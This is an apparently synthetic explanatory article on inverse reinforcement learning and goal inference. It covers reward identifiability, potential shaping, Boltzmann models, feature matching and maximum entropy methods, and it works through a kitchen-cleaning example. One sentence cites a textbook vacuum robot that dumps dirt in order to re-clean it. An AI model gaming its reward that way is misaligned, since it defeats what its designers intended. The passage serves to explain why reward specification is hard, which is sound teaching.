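# Inferring human preferences from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, goal inference, and their limits for highly capable systems

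## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A computer system, the learner, observes a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or another machine, and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Cognitive scientists study a closely related problem, called goal inference or inverse planning, in which they look for the goal, and often the beliefs, that would best explain a series of actions. Engineers have used such methods to fly helicopters and recommend driving routes, and economists use nearly identical ones to predict the effects of taxes. Some AI researchers hope that very capable systems could learn human values this way, since nobody can write those values down in full.

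Inverse reinforcement learning gets its name from reversing reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In chess, for example, the reward is easy to specify: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function.

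### The forward problem and its inverse

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

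A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for nine tenths of the same reward today. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, and the usual tool for it is the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

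Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′. Q and V are therefore defined in terms of each other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that discounting guarantees exactly one solution. Once an algorithm has found it, the best policy is to take the action with the largest Q-value in every state.

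A kitchen makes a small enough example. It is either tidy or messy, and each evening its owner either cleans it or leaves it. If she cleans, it is tidy the next day; if she leaves it, it is messy. A tidy day is worth 2 to her and a messy day nothing, an evening's cleaning costs her 1, and γ is 0.9. Solving the equation gives these Q-values:

| State today | Clean | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | 9.2 |
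| Messy | 8 | 7.2 |

In both states, cleaning is worth 0.8 more than not cleaning, so the best policy is to clean every evening. The difference is 0.8 because cleaning lowers tonight's reward by 1 but brings a tidy day worth 2 tomorrow, which is worth 1.8 tonight after discounting.

Now suppose the value the owner places on a tidy day, previously 2, is an unknown x. A learner observes her cleaning evening after evening, and already has a model of how the kitchen works and the penalty she assigns to effort. If she always takes the action with the higher Q-value, then 0.9x must be more than 1, so x is above roughly 1.11. Arora and Doshi define the general problem similarly, as determining the reward function that best explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward function. In this example, the behaviour only narrows x to a range,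 and even that requires knowing in advance that the reward has this simple form. In general, a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Why infer a reward function at all

Goals are hard to write down. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often spend significant effort tweaking a reward function until its optimal policy performs the task they had in mind. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into heavy motorway traffic. A designer might give +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the cars and −1 for one that increases it. This leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in too close to the car behind, and the designer has to weigh each addition against the others. Omissions can lead to bad behaviour, because an optimiser will exploit whatever the reward function permits.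 In a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up.

People make such trade-offs constantly without stating them, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed IRL for these tasks, with driving as their example. In a well-known later application, which Arora and Doshi describe, engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded flights, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

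A reward function also still applies when the environment changes, whereas even a slight change can make a copied policy useless. Arora and Doshi credit this observation to Russell. Suppose the kitchen's owner stops cooking, so that a tidy kitchen stays tidy and a messy one stays messy until somebody cleans it. A robot that copied her old policy would keep cleaning every evening, even when the kitchen was already tidy. A robot that had inferred her reward function and solved the forward problem again would clean once and stop, whichever value of x above 1.11 it had chosen.

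Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged robot "ant". When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller that had learned to imitate the demonstrator failed completely, but an inferred reward function allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. Inferred rewards do not always transfer to new conditions, however. Rawat and Rust warn that if the learner fails to separate a driver's preferences from the behaviour of city traffic, a car that drives well in the city may do badly on country roads.

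Behavioural cloning, the obvious alternative to inferring preferences, copies the actions directly. The programmer collects pairs of states and actions and uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the action from the state, without assuming that the actions serve any purpose. This may be enough when demonstrations are plentiful and conditions are stable. But a cloned policy has little information about how to act in situations unlike those in the data, and it contains no objective that could be optimised to exceed the demonstrator's skill.

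Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chat assistants, learns a reward function from people's stated comparisons rather than from their behaviour. A person looks at two pieces of the machine's behaviour and says which is better, and the learner fits a reward function that scores the preferred one higher. In experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind ran in 2017 on Atari games and simple robot tasks, the person's only role was to make these comparisons. Because she only has to judge the behaviour, she can teach a robot a backflip that she could never perform. The drawback is that someone has to ask her for comparisons, whereas people produce ordinary behaviour without being asked.

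### Where the idea came from

Economists were inferring people's wants from their choices long before computer scientists were. Under the principle of revealed preference, a shopper who could have afforded either of two baskets, and buys one of them, has shown which she prefers. Structural estimation, which economists developed for sequences of decisions in the 1980s, applies the same idea to choices whose consequences unfold over years. Economists use it mainly to predict behaviour under policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for a simple statistical forecast of what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under different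 taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Control engineers have also tried to infer objectives from behaviour. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which measures of performance would make a given control law optimal. A control law is the rule by which a controller reacts to the state of a system. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Other engineers asked the same question about people operating manual controls. They assumed that the operator was optimising something and computed what it could be.

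Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The abstract cites the economists' work, including Sargent's estimates of the demand for labour and a paper by Rust on whether people behave as an optimal planner would. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for picking one. According to Rawat and Rust, they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that act successfully in a particular domain. In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another's actions in a similar way, by running a model of planning backwards.

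By 2015 Russell was advocating the approach as a way for machines to learn values too complex to codify by hand. A household robot might learn from observing people that it shouldn't cook the family's cat, without anyone having told it. Hand-written rewards are risky because a machine that is very good at pursuing its objective would turn a mistake in that objective into a large one. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. A machine could instead learn from human behaviour, which is full of evidence about what people care about and how they trade one thing against another. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues, in machine-learning terms, that small errors in a written specification can have bad results, but learning algorithms are good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space, so perhaps the specification could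 be learned from data.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much a learner has to infer depends on what it will do with the result. For a bounded task it needs only the preferences that bear on that task, and inferring these is called narrow value learning. In the largest real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, for example, M. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It contains nothing about what travellers want from life, because recommending routes doesn't require it. If the model gets a preference slightly wrong, a traveller takes a slightly worse route and can ignore the advice next time.

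Ambitious value learning aims to find a utility function (a score for whole courses of events, treated here as equivalent to a reward function) that captures what humans care about. The goal is that a system far better than people at optimising this function would make the world better for them than they could have done themselves. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts this with the many uses of IRL that aim at imitation and so could at best match human performance. To exceed human performance, the learner must distinguish what people wanted from where they went wrong, because a system that treats their mistakes as preferences will pursue the mistakes too, and more effectively than they did.

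The essay is about whether this is possible even in principle, so it assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The learner could even put a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of their life so far, and record what they do. The essay also sets aside practical dangers, such as a system acting on its utility function before it has learned enough. Even under these assumptions, its author writes in the discussion below it that the goal is difficult and probably the wrong one to aim for.

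In that discussion, a reader objected to the simulations on the grounds that someone who has lived a different life may be a different person with different values, in which case no number of simulated lives would yield one consistent utility function. The author replied that, if true, this would defeat every framework in which an AI optimises some expected utility, not just this one. One possible fix is to start from the person as they are today and count all their experience so far as part of them. Even then, their values may remain unsettled, since hearing one convincing moral argument rather than another could change their aims in life. A route planner can work despite this indeterminacy, but it is much less clear that a system acting on a person's behalf across their whole life could.

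### Behaviour, a model of the world and a model of the person

Every method of inference, narrow or ambitious, needs all three. In a textbook MDP the behaviour is a list of states and actions, but real observations are video frames, clicks and sensor logs, and somebody has to decide which events count as the person's actions and what else she could have done. *IRL in General Environments* points out that proposals often leave that step unspecified.

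The inferred reward depends on the model of the world, which gives the likely consequences of each action. Suppose the kitchen's owner has a flatmate who cooks at midnight and undoes her work on a random half of nights. The same nightly cleaning now implies that x is above 2.22, twice the earlier figure, because she is putting in the same effort for half the chance of a tidy day. Strictly, the inference depends on what she believes her chances are. Many methods assume that her beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

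Inferring what a person wants from what she does requires a model of how her wants lead to actions. The learner in the example assumed that the owner always takes the action with the higher Q-value and counts tomorrow at nine tenths of today. If she counts tomorrow at only half, and there is no flatmate, her cleaning implies that x is above 2. If she cleans from habit, it implies nothing about x. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward function from a policy always requires some view of how the two are related. In Russell's original statement of the problem, the learner receives measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task is to find the reward function that the agent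 is optimising, and the only model of the agent's mind is the assumption, built into that task, that it optimises one. Rawat and Rust remark that people evidently cannot be perfect optimisers, since a program, AlphaZero, can beat any of them at chess or Go.

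## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the learner watches the kitchen's owner clean every evening for years. It will know her policy perfectly but may still be unable to tell whether she wants a tidy kitchen or enjoys cleaning. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell treated the lack of identifiability as a key issue from the start. They called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

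### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions belong to that set. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. Write P_π for the table of probabilities with which the demonstrator's policy π leads from each state to each other state, and P_a for the same table when she takes action a instead. The value V of following π is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever π leads:

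V = R + γ P_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity matrix. Taking action a once and then going back to π is worth R + γP_a V. If π is optimal, this can't be more than R + γP_π V in any state. Today's reward R appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition in this form, and Songhwai Oh derives it from the definition of optimality in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The condition means that no other action would have led the demonstrator to a better future, on average, than the one she took.

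In the kitchen example, if the reward depends only on the state, the condition is just that a tidy day is worth at least as much as a messy one. Rewards of 5 for tidy and −5 for messy satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and 999.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it too, as Mario Martin points out in his lecture slides on the method. Every action then leads to the same total reward, so cleaning every evening is optimal, and so is anything else the owner might do. Any other constant reward has the same effect. Excluding constants doesn't help much if the reward can also depend on the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the learner can assign a positive reward to whatever the demonstrator does in each state and zero to everything else, which fits any policy.

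### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Some members of the set are related in simple ways. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

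γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of state. Over a sequence of states, these additions almost entirely cancel. The first contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contains −Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into −γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than scaling and shaping can change the optimal policy.

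The kitchen shows how different two such reward functions can look. The owner gets 2 for a tidy day and pays 1 for cleaning. Call this the tidiness reward, and give the tidy state a potential of 2 and the messy state a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, shaping gives:

| Kitchen today | Tonight | Tidiness reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Clean | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tidy | Leave | 2 | −2 | 0 |
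| Messy | Clean | −1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Messy | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum, called the cleaning reward here, is the reward function of someone who gets 0.8 from the act of cleaning and doesn't care about the state of the kitchen. Under either function, cleaning beats leaving by 0.8 in both states, so the owner should clean every evening.

Now suppose again that she stops cooking, so that the kitchen changes only when she cleans it. The Q-values become:

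| Kitchen today | Tonight | Tidiness reward | Cleaning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Clean | 19 | 8 |
| Tidy | Leave | 20 | 7.2 |
| Messy | Clean | 17 | 8 |
| Messy | Leave | 15.3 | 7.2 |

With the tidiness reward, she cleans a messy kitchen once and then stops, but with the cleaning reward she scrubs even a spotless kitchen every night. In the earlier version of this example, a robot that had inferred her reward function always stopped in time, but only because it already had the information that cleaning had negative reward for her.

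This is consistent with the theorem because the shaping term depends on the next day's state. While she cooked, leaving always led to a mess the next day, so the learner could treat the −2 in the second row as part of the reward for leaving. Once leaving a tidy kitchen keeps it tidy, the correct shaping term is −0.2, and a learner that still uses −2 has a different reward function.

### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

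So far we have assumed that the owner makes no mistakes. Many algorithms instead assume Boltzmann rationality, which means she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). β measures how reliably she picks the better action. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Mistakes of this kind are informative because she makes fewer of them when more is at stake. With β at 1 and a difference of 0.8 between the Q-values, she cleans on about 69 per cent of evenings. A learner that knows β can recover the difference from that rate, since the natural logarithm of 0.69/0.31 is 0.8. If it also knows that cleaning has a reward of −1, it can find the value x of a tidy day by solving 0.9x − 1 = 0.8, which gives x = 2. If the owner never made mistakes, the learner could conclude only that x is above 1.11.

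*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for possible next states while keeping each action's average reward in each state the same. It also allows any reward for impossible transitions. The learner can identify the reward's scale only because it knows β. Otherwise, it couldn't tell a careful person with weak preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

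The tidiness and cleaning rewards differ by potential shaping, so they predict the same 69 per cent, and no amount of data from this kitchen will separate them. Cao and colleagues prove the general result for a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping her choices random. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces π and makes v the value of each state:

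f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The learner observes π but is free to choose v. Counting unknowns also shows this freedom. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the learner gets only n × (k − 1) independent numbers from the policy. The n missing numbers are the values of v. In the kitchen example, the learner needs four numbers and observes two.

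Cao and colleagues point out that setting v to a constant, which may look neutral, amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future, and that many IRL methods tacitly do this. In the kitchen example, a constant v gives the cleaning reward, shifted by a constant.

Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity, but the resulting answer may be wrong. If the learner assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the only solution left, apart from adding a constant, is that a tidy day is worth 0.89 more than a messy one and cleaning itself carries no penalty. That fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is false if she dislikes cleaning.

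How much a learner gains from a person's mistakes also depends on whether they follow the pattern it assumes. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behaviour. If her errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. The learner gets less information from error-free comparisons, since they show only which piece she prefers, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues caution that the first result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that human demonstrations are rarely exactly Boltzmann-rational.

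These theorems also assume unlimited data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward function from the set that fits the behaviour, and gives guarantees for estimating it from finite samples. More data bring the estimate closer to that reward function, which may not be the person's own.

### How more varied data shrink the set

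The ambiguity arises because a Q-value combines today's reward with the value of tomorrow's state, and data that separate the two can remove it. Suppose the learner also observes a second owner who has the same reward function but values tomorrow only half as much as today. With the tidiness reward, her advantage from cleaning is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so she cleans on half of evenings. With the cleaning reward, the advantage is still 0.8, so she cleans on 69 per cent. If she is seen to clean on half of evenings, the two owners' behaviour gives the equations 0.9d − c = 0.8 and 0.5d − c = 0, where d is the value of a tidy day and c is the penalty for cleaning. The only solution is d = 2 and c = 1.

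Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two demonstrators share a reward function but have different discount rates or live in environments with different dynamics, their behaviour determines that function up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough. Adding a constant never affects behaviour here, so observing more behaviour could not narrow the answer further. The size of the difference matters in practice because the learner has to estimate the policies from data. If the discount rates were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured advantages would move the estimate of d by 1, half its true value. The theorem also requires the learner to know both discount rates and to know that the demonstrators want the same things, which are strong assumptions when their preferences are what the learner is trying to infer.

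A deadline can also help distinguish the two rewards, even with a single demonstrator. Suppose the owner will move out on Sunday and doesn't care what happens to the kitchen afterwards. With the tidiness reward, cleaning on the last evening lowers her reward by 1 and brings no later benefit, so with β at 1 she cleans with a probability of only 27 per cent. With the cleaning reward, the probability is still 69 per cent. Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon (2021) analysed such problems for environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments that involve chance. The reward function must stay the same as the deadline approaches, and the learner must know what the final state is worth to the demonstrator. The environment must also be varied enough. For example, if it alternates strictly between two groups of states, the learner can add c to every reward in one group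 and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without changing the predicted behaviour.

Even a demonstrator who makes no mistakes can be informative if the learner chooses the experiments. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that observing a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward function up to scaling and an added constant. Similarly, in the kitchen example, suppose the learner can set the probability p that the owner's cleaning lasts until morning, and that she knows p. She cleans if 0.9px is more than 1. If she still cleans at p = 0.75, x is above 1.48. If she also cleans at 0.6 but not at 0.5, x is between 1.85 and 2.22, and further trials could narrow the range as far as the learner likes. The learner can only measure x relative to the cost of cleaning, though, because doubling both would leave every choice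 the same.

### Methods that return the whole set

A learner can report the feasible reward set instead of picking one reward function. This set contains every reward function under which the model of the person predicts the observed behaviour. Skalse (2025) reports in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) extended Cao and colleagues' characterisation to environments with constraints and analysed how much data the inference needs. *Offline Inverse RL* deals with a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. Such recordings may leave out situations that a planner could reach. An earlier method by Zhao and colleagues (2023) handled these gaps pessimistically, but it worked only when the policy that produced the recordings was close enough to the expert's.

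Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that anyone in the data behaves optimally. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy. The learner keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. The method needs no formula for how people make mistakes.

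Suppose the owner's brother has the same tastes and an identical kitchen, but never cleans. Starting from a tidy kitchen, he gets x on the first day and nothing afterwards, while cleaning every evening would be worth 10(x − 1). If the learner knows that he loses at most 9 by never cleaning, then 9x − 10 is at most 9, so x is at most 2.11. The owner's behaviour can't give an upper limit, because she would clean every evening however large x was. But if the learner knows only that she loses at most 1 by doing so, her behaviour still shows that x is at least 1.

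Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, and Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the set must shrink. In their condition, rewards are scaled to be non-negative and add up to 1, and N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited. One reward function that fits those demonstrators perfectly assigns 1/N to each of these pairs and 0 to all others. If a new demonstrator spends a share α of her discounted time on other pairs, she loses α/N under this function. The learner can rule the function out if her declared limit on this loss is below α/N.

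More surprisingly, Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the right set of reward functions even when every demonstrator is poor, provided the demonstrators cover enough of the task and their declared limits are tight. The brother actually loses 8, and if the learner had known that, the upper limit on x would have been exactly 2. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which the new method's error bound can be made arbitrarily small, while two standard approaches, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranking the demonstrators, remain wrong by a fixed amount.

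These guarantees depend on the declared limits, and a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function. Setting the limits requires knowing how badly each person does under that function, which the learner is still trying to infer. The set also still contains useless reward functions, such as the one that rewards everything equally, so a system that has to act needs another rule for choosing from the set.

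### When the ambiguity matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. This is usually the case if the learner only has to plan in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. They show that recordings of an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator contain enough information to find an optimal policy there. For the optimal demonstrator, they assume that she takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An action she never takes must then be worse than the ones she does, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour are an exception, because they show only which piece is better, and planning under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

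Imitation is therefore an easy case. As Skalse observes in his thesis, a system that uses IRL to copy someone needn't get her true intentions right, as long as the inferred reward helps it copy her. A system meant to understand what she wants must get them right. Economic forecasts also require getting people's preferences right, and Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policies change.

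A change of environment can remove almost every constraint on the inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues consider reward functions that may depend on the next state, and data, such as optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour, that leave the learner free to redistribute reward among next states. They prove that for every state and action where the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function can fit the data perfectly and still have any expected value under the new dynamics. The result is this strong because the reward may depend on the next state. But the kitchen's two reward functions depend only on the state and the action, and they still favour different policies when the owner stops cooking. If the kitchen is already tidy, a robot that had inferred the cleaning reward would follow a policy worth 10 by the owner's actual reward function, while leaving the kitchen alone is worth 20.

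## How algorithms choose one reward function

The main algorithms differ in how they pick one reward function from the many that fit the behaviour, and in how often they have to solve the forward problem, which takes most of the computation.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to act well without picking the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as driving in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the list of weights, so that R(s) = w · φ(s). Features then add up over time just as rewards do:

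μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of policy π. The policy's expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. Near matches are almost as good. If μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the list of weights has length at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

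A policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's therefore achieves a return within ε of hers under her reward function, even if the learner never identifies that function.

The algorithm takes as inputs a model of the environment without its reward, the features, some recorded demonstrations and a program that solves the forward problem. It runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
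2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

The algorithm outputs a list of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the demonstrator. A person can choose one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average features match the demonstrator's. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee both grow at most in proportion to k log k, where k is the number of features. Each round requires fully solving the forward problem.

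The kitchen example can be described with two features, a tidy day and an evening's cleaning (features may depend on actions too). Starting from a tidy kitchen with γ at 0.9, the owner's nightly cleaning has feature expectations (10, 10), and never cleaning has (1, 0). If the learner starts with the policy of never cleaning, the difference is (9, 10), and the widest-margin weights point in the same direction, with 0.67 for a tidy day and 0.74 for cleaning. Under those weights the best policy is to clean every evening, which matches the owner exactly, so the algorithm stops after one round. It has found the right policy, but with a reward function that treats cleaning as something she enjoys, when she dislikes it. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and not the recovery of the true reward.

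They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which a few regions carried rewards and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. It approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's actions. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and all five resembled the original driving. The fifth style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone else, and its learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane and 0.01 for collisions. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so they could judge the policies only by their resemblance to the original driving.

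### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. Imperfect demonstrations made this worse, since matching them could require a mixture of policies. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one. Of all the probability distributions over paths whose average features match the demonstrations, the learner takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the one least committed to any particular path. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

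P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f is the path's total features, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely.

The maximum entropy model applies the exponential formula to whole sequences of decisions, whereas the Boltzmann model from the previous section applies it separately to each decision. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes across a town. At the first junction she chooses between the ring road and the centre, and in the centre she chooses between the high street and the back streets. The Boltzmann model gives the ring road a probability of one half and the other two routes a quarter each, because the first junction offers two equally good turnings. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues favour the maximum entropy model, arguing that a route's probability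 shouldn't depend on how many junctions lie along it.

The learner fits the weights θ by maximising the probability of the observed paths. The gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights, is the average feature values in the data minus their expected values under the model. Suppose a commuter has the three routes below and the learner has recorded how often she takes each.

| Route | Time (tens of minutes) | Turns | Observed | Predicted at first | After one step |
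|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 3 | 0 | 20% | 33% | 28% |
| High street | 1 | 2 | 70% | 33% | 51% |
| Back streets | 2 | 4 | 10% | 33% | 21% |

With both weights at zero, the model predicts an average of 2 units of time and 2 turns per trip. Her actual averages are 1.5 and 1.8. The gradient is therefore (−0.5, −0.2), and with a step size of 1 these become the new weights. The routes now have rewards of −1.5, −0.9 and −1.8, which give the predictions in the last column. Further steps bring the weights to about −1.07 for ten minutes and −0.44 for a turn, where the predicted averages match her actual ones. With those weights, she would drive about four minutes longer to avoid one turn.

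A real city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and adds up exp(reward) over all the onward paths from each junction. Each turning's share of that sum is its probability. The forward pass starts at the origin and follows those probabilities to find how often the driver is expected to use each road. Both passes run again for every gradient step. The method produces a single policy and a single list of weights. When each action has only one possible outcome, it also can't get stuck at weights that are only locally the best. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds because the policy's expected features match the demonstrated ones at the end of learning.

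However, much of the choice depends on which features the model includes. If the commuter avoids the back streets because a former employer lives there, but the model includes only time and turns, it will attribute her aversion to those two features.

### Random outcomes

Ziebart and colleagues offered only an approximation for environments that involve chance, and its errors are systematic. Suppose one road always has a reward of −2, while another crosses a lifting bridge and has a reward of 0 if the bridge is down and −4 if it is up, with even odds. The two roads have the same average reward. The 2008 method averages exp(reward) over the two outcomes, which gives the bridge a weight of 0.51 against 0.14 for the safe road. It therefore predicts that an indifferent driver will take the bridge 79 per cent of the time. If she divides her trips evenly, the method wrongly infers that she dislikes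 something about the bridge.

Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy of a path includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the driver's choices, and that this biases the model towards risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choices. The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the features chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Q has the same definition as in the first section, except that the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over actions instead of the largest Q-value:

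V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)
The model now takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so both roads have a value of −2 and it predicts an even split between them. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features.

Rawat and Rust show that economists had been estimating almost exactly this model since the 1980s. The economists attributed the randomness in a person's choices to influences the researcher can't see. The same formula describes the demonstrator in the previous section who gets a bonus for keeping her choices random. The learner therefore faces the same ambiguity as before and can't tell the tidiness reward from the cleaning reward unless the choice of features rules one out.

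### Neural networks and adversarial training

The methods so far require a list of all states, the probabilities of moving between them, and hand-chosen features, none of which are available for a robot arm. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, keeps the maximum entropy model but estimates its gradient from samples. As Rawat and Rust describe it, a neural network computes the reward, and a second component, the policy, produces sample trajectories. After each change to the reward, the learner improves the policy for only a few iterations instead of solving the forward problem completely. Because the samples then come from a policy that isn't yet optimal, the learner reweights them to correct for the mismatch. The learner ends with both a policy and a reward function.

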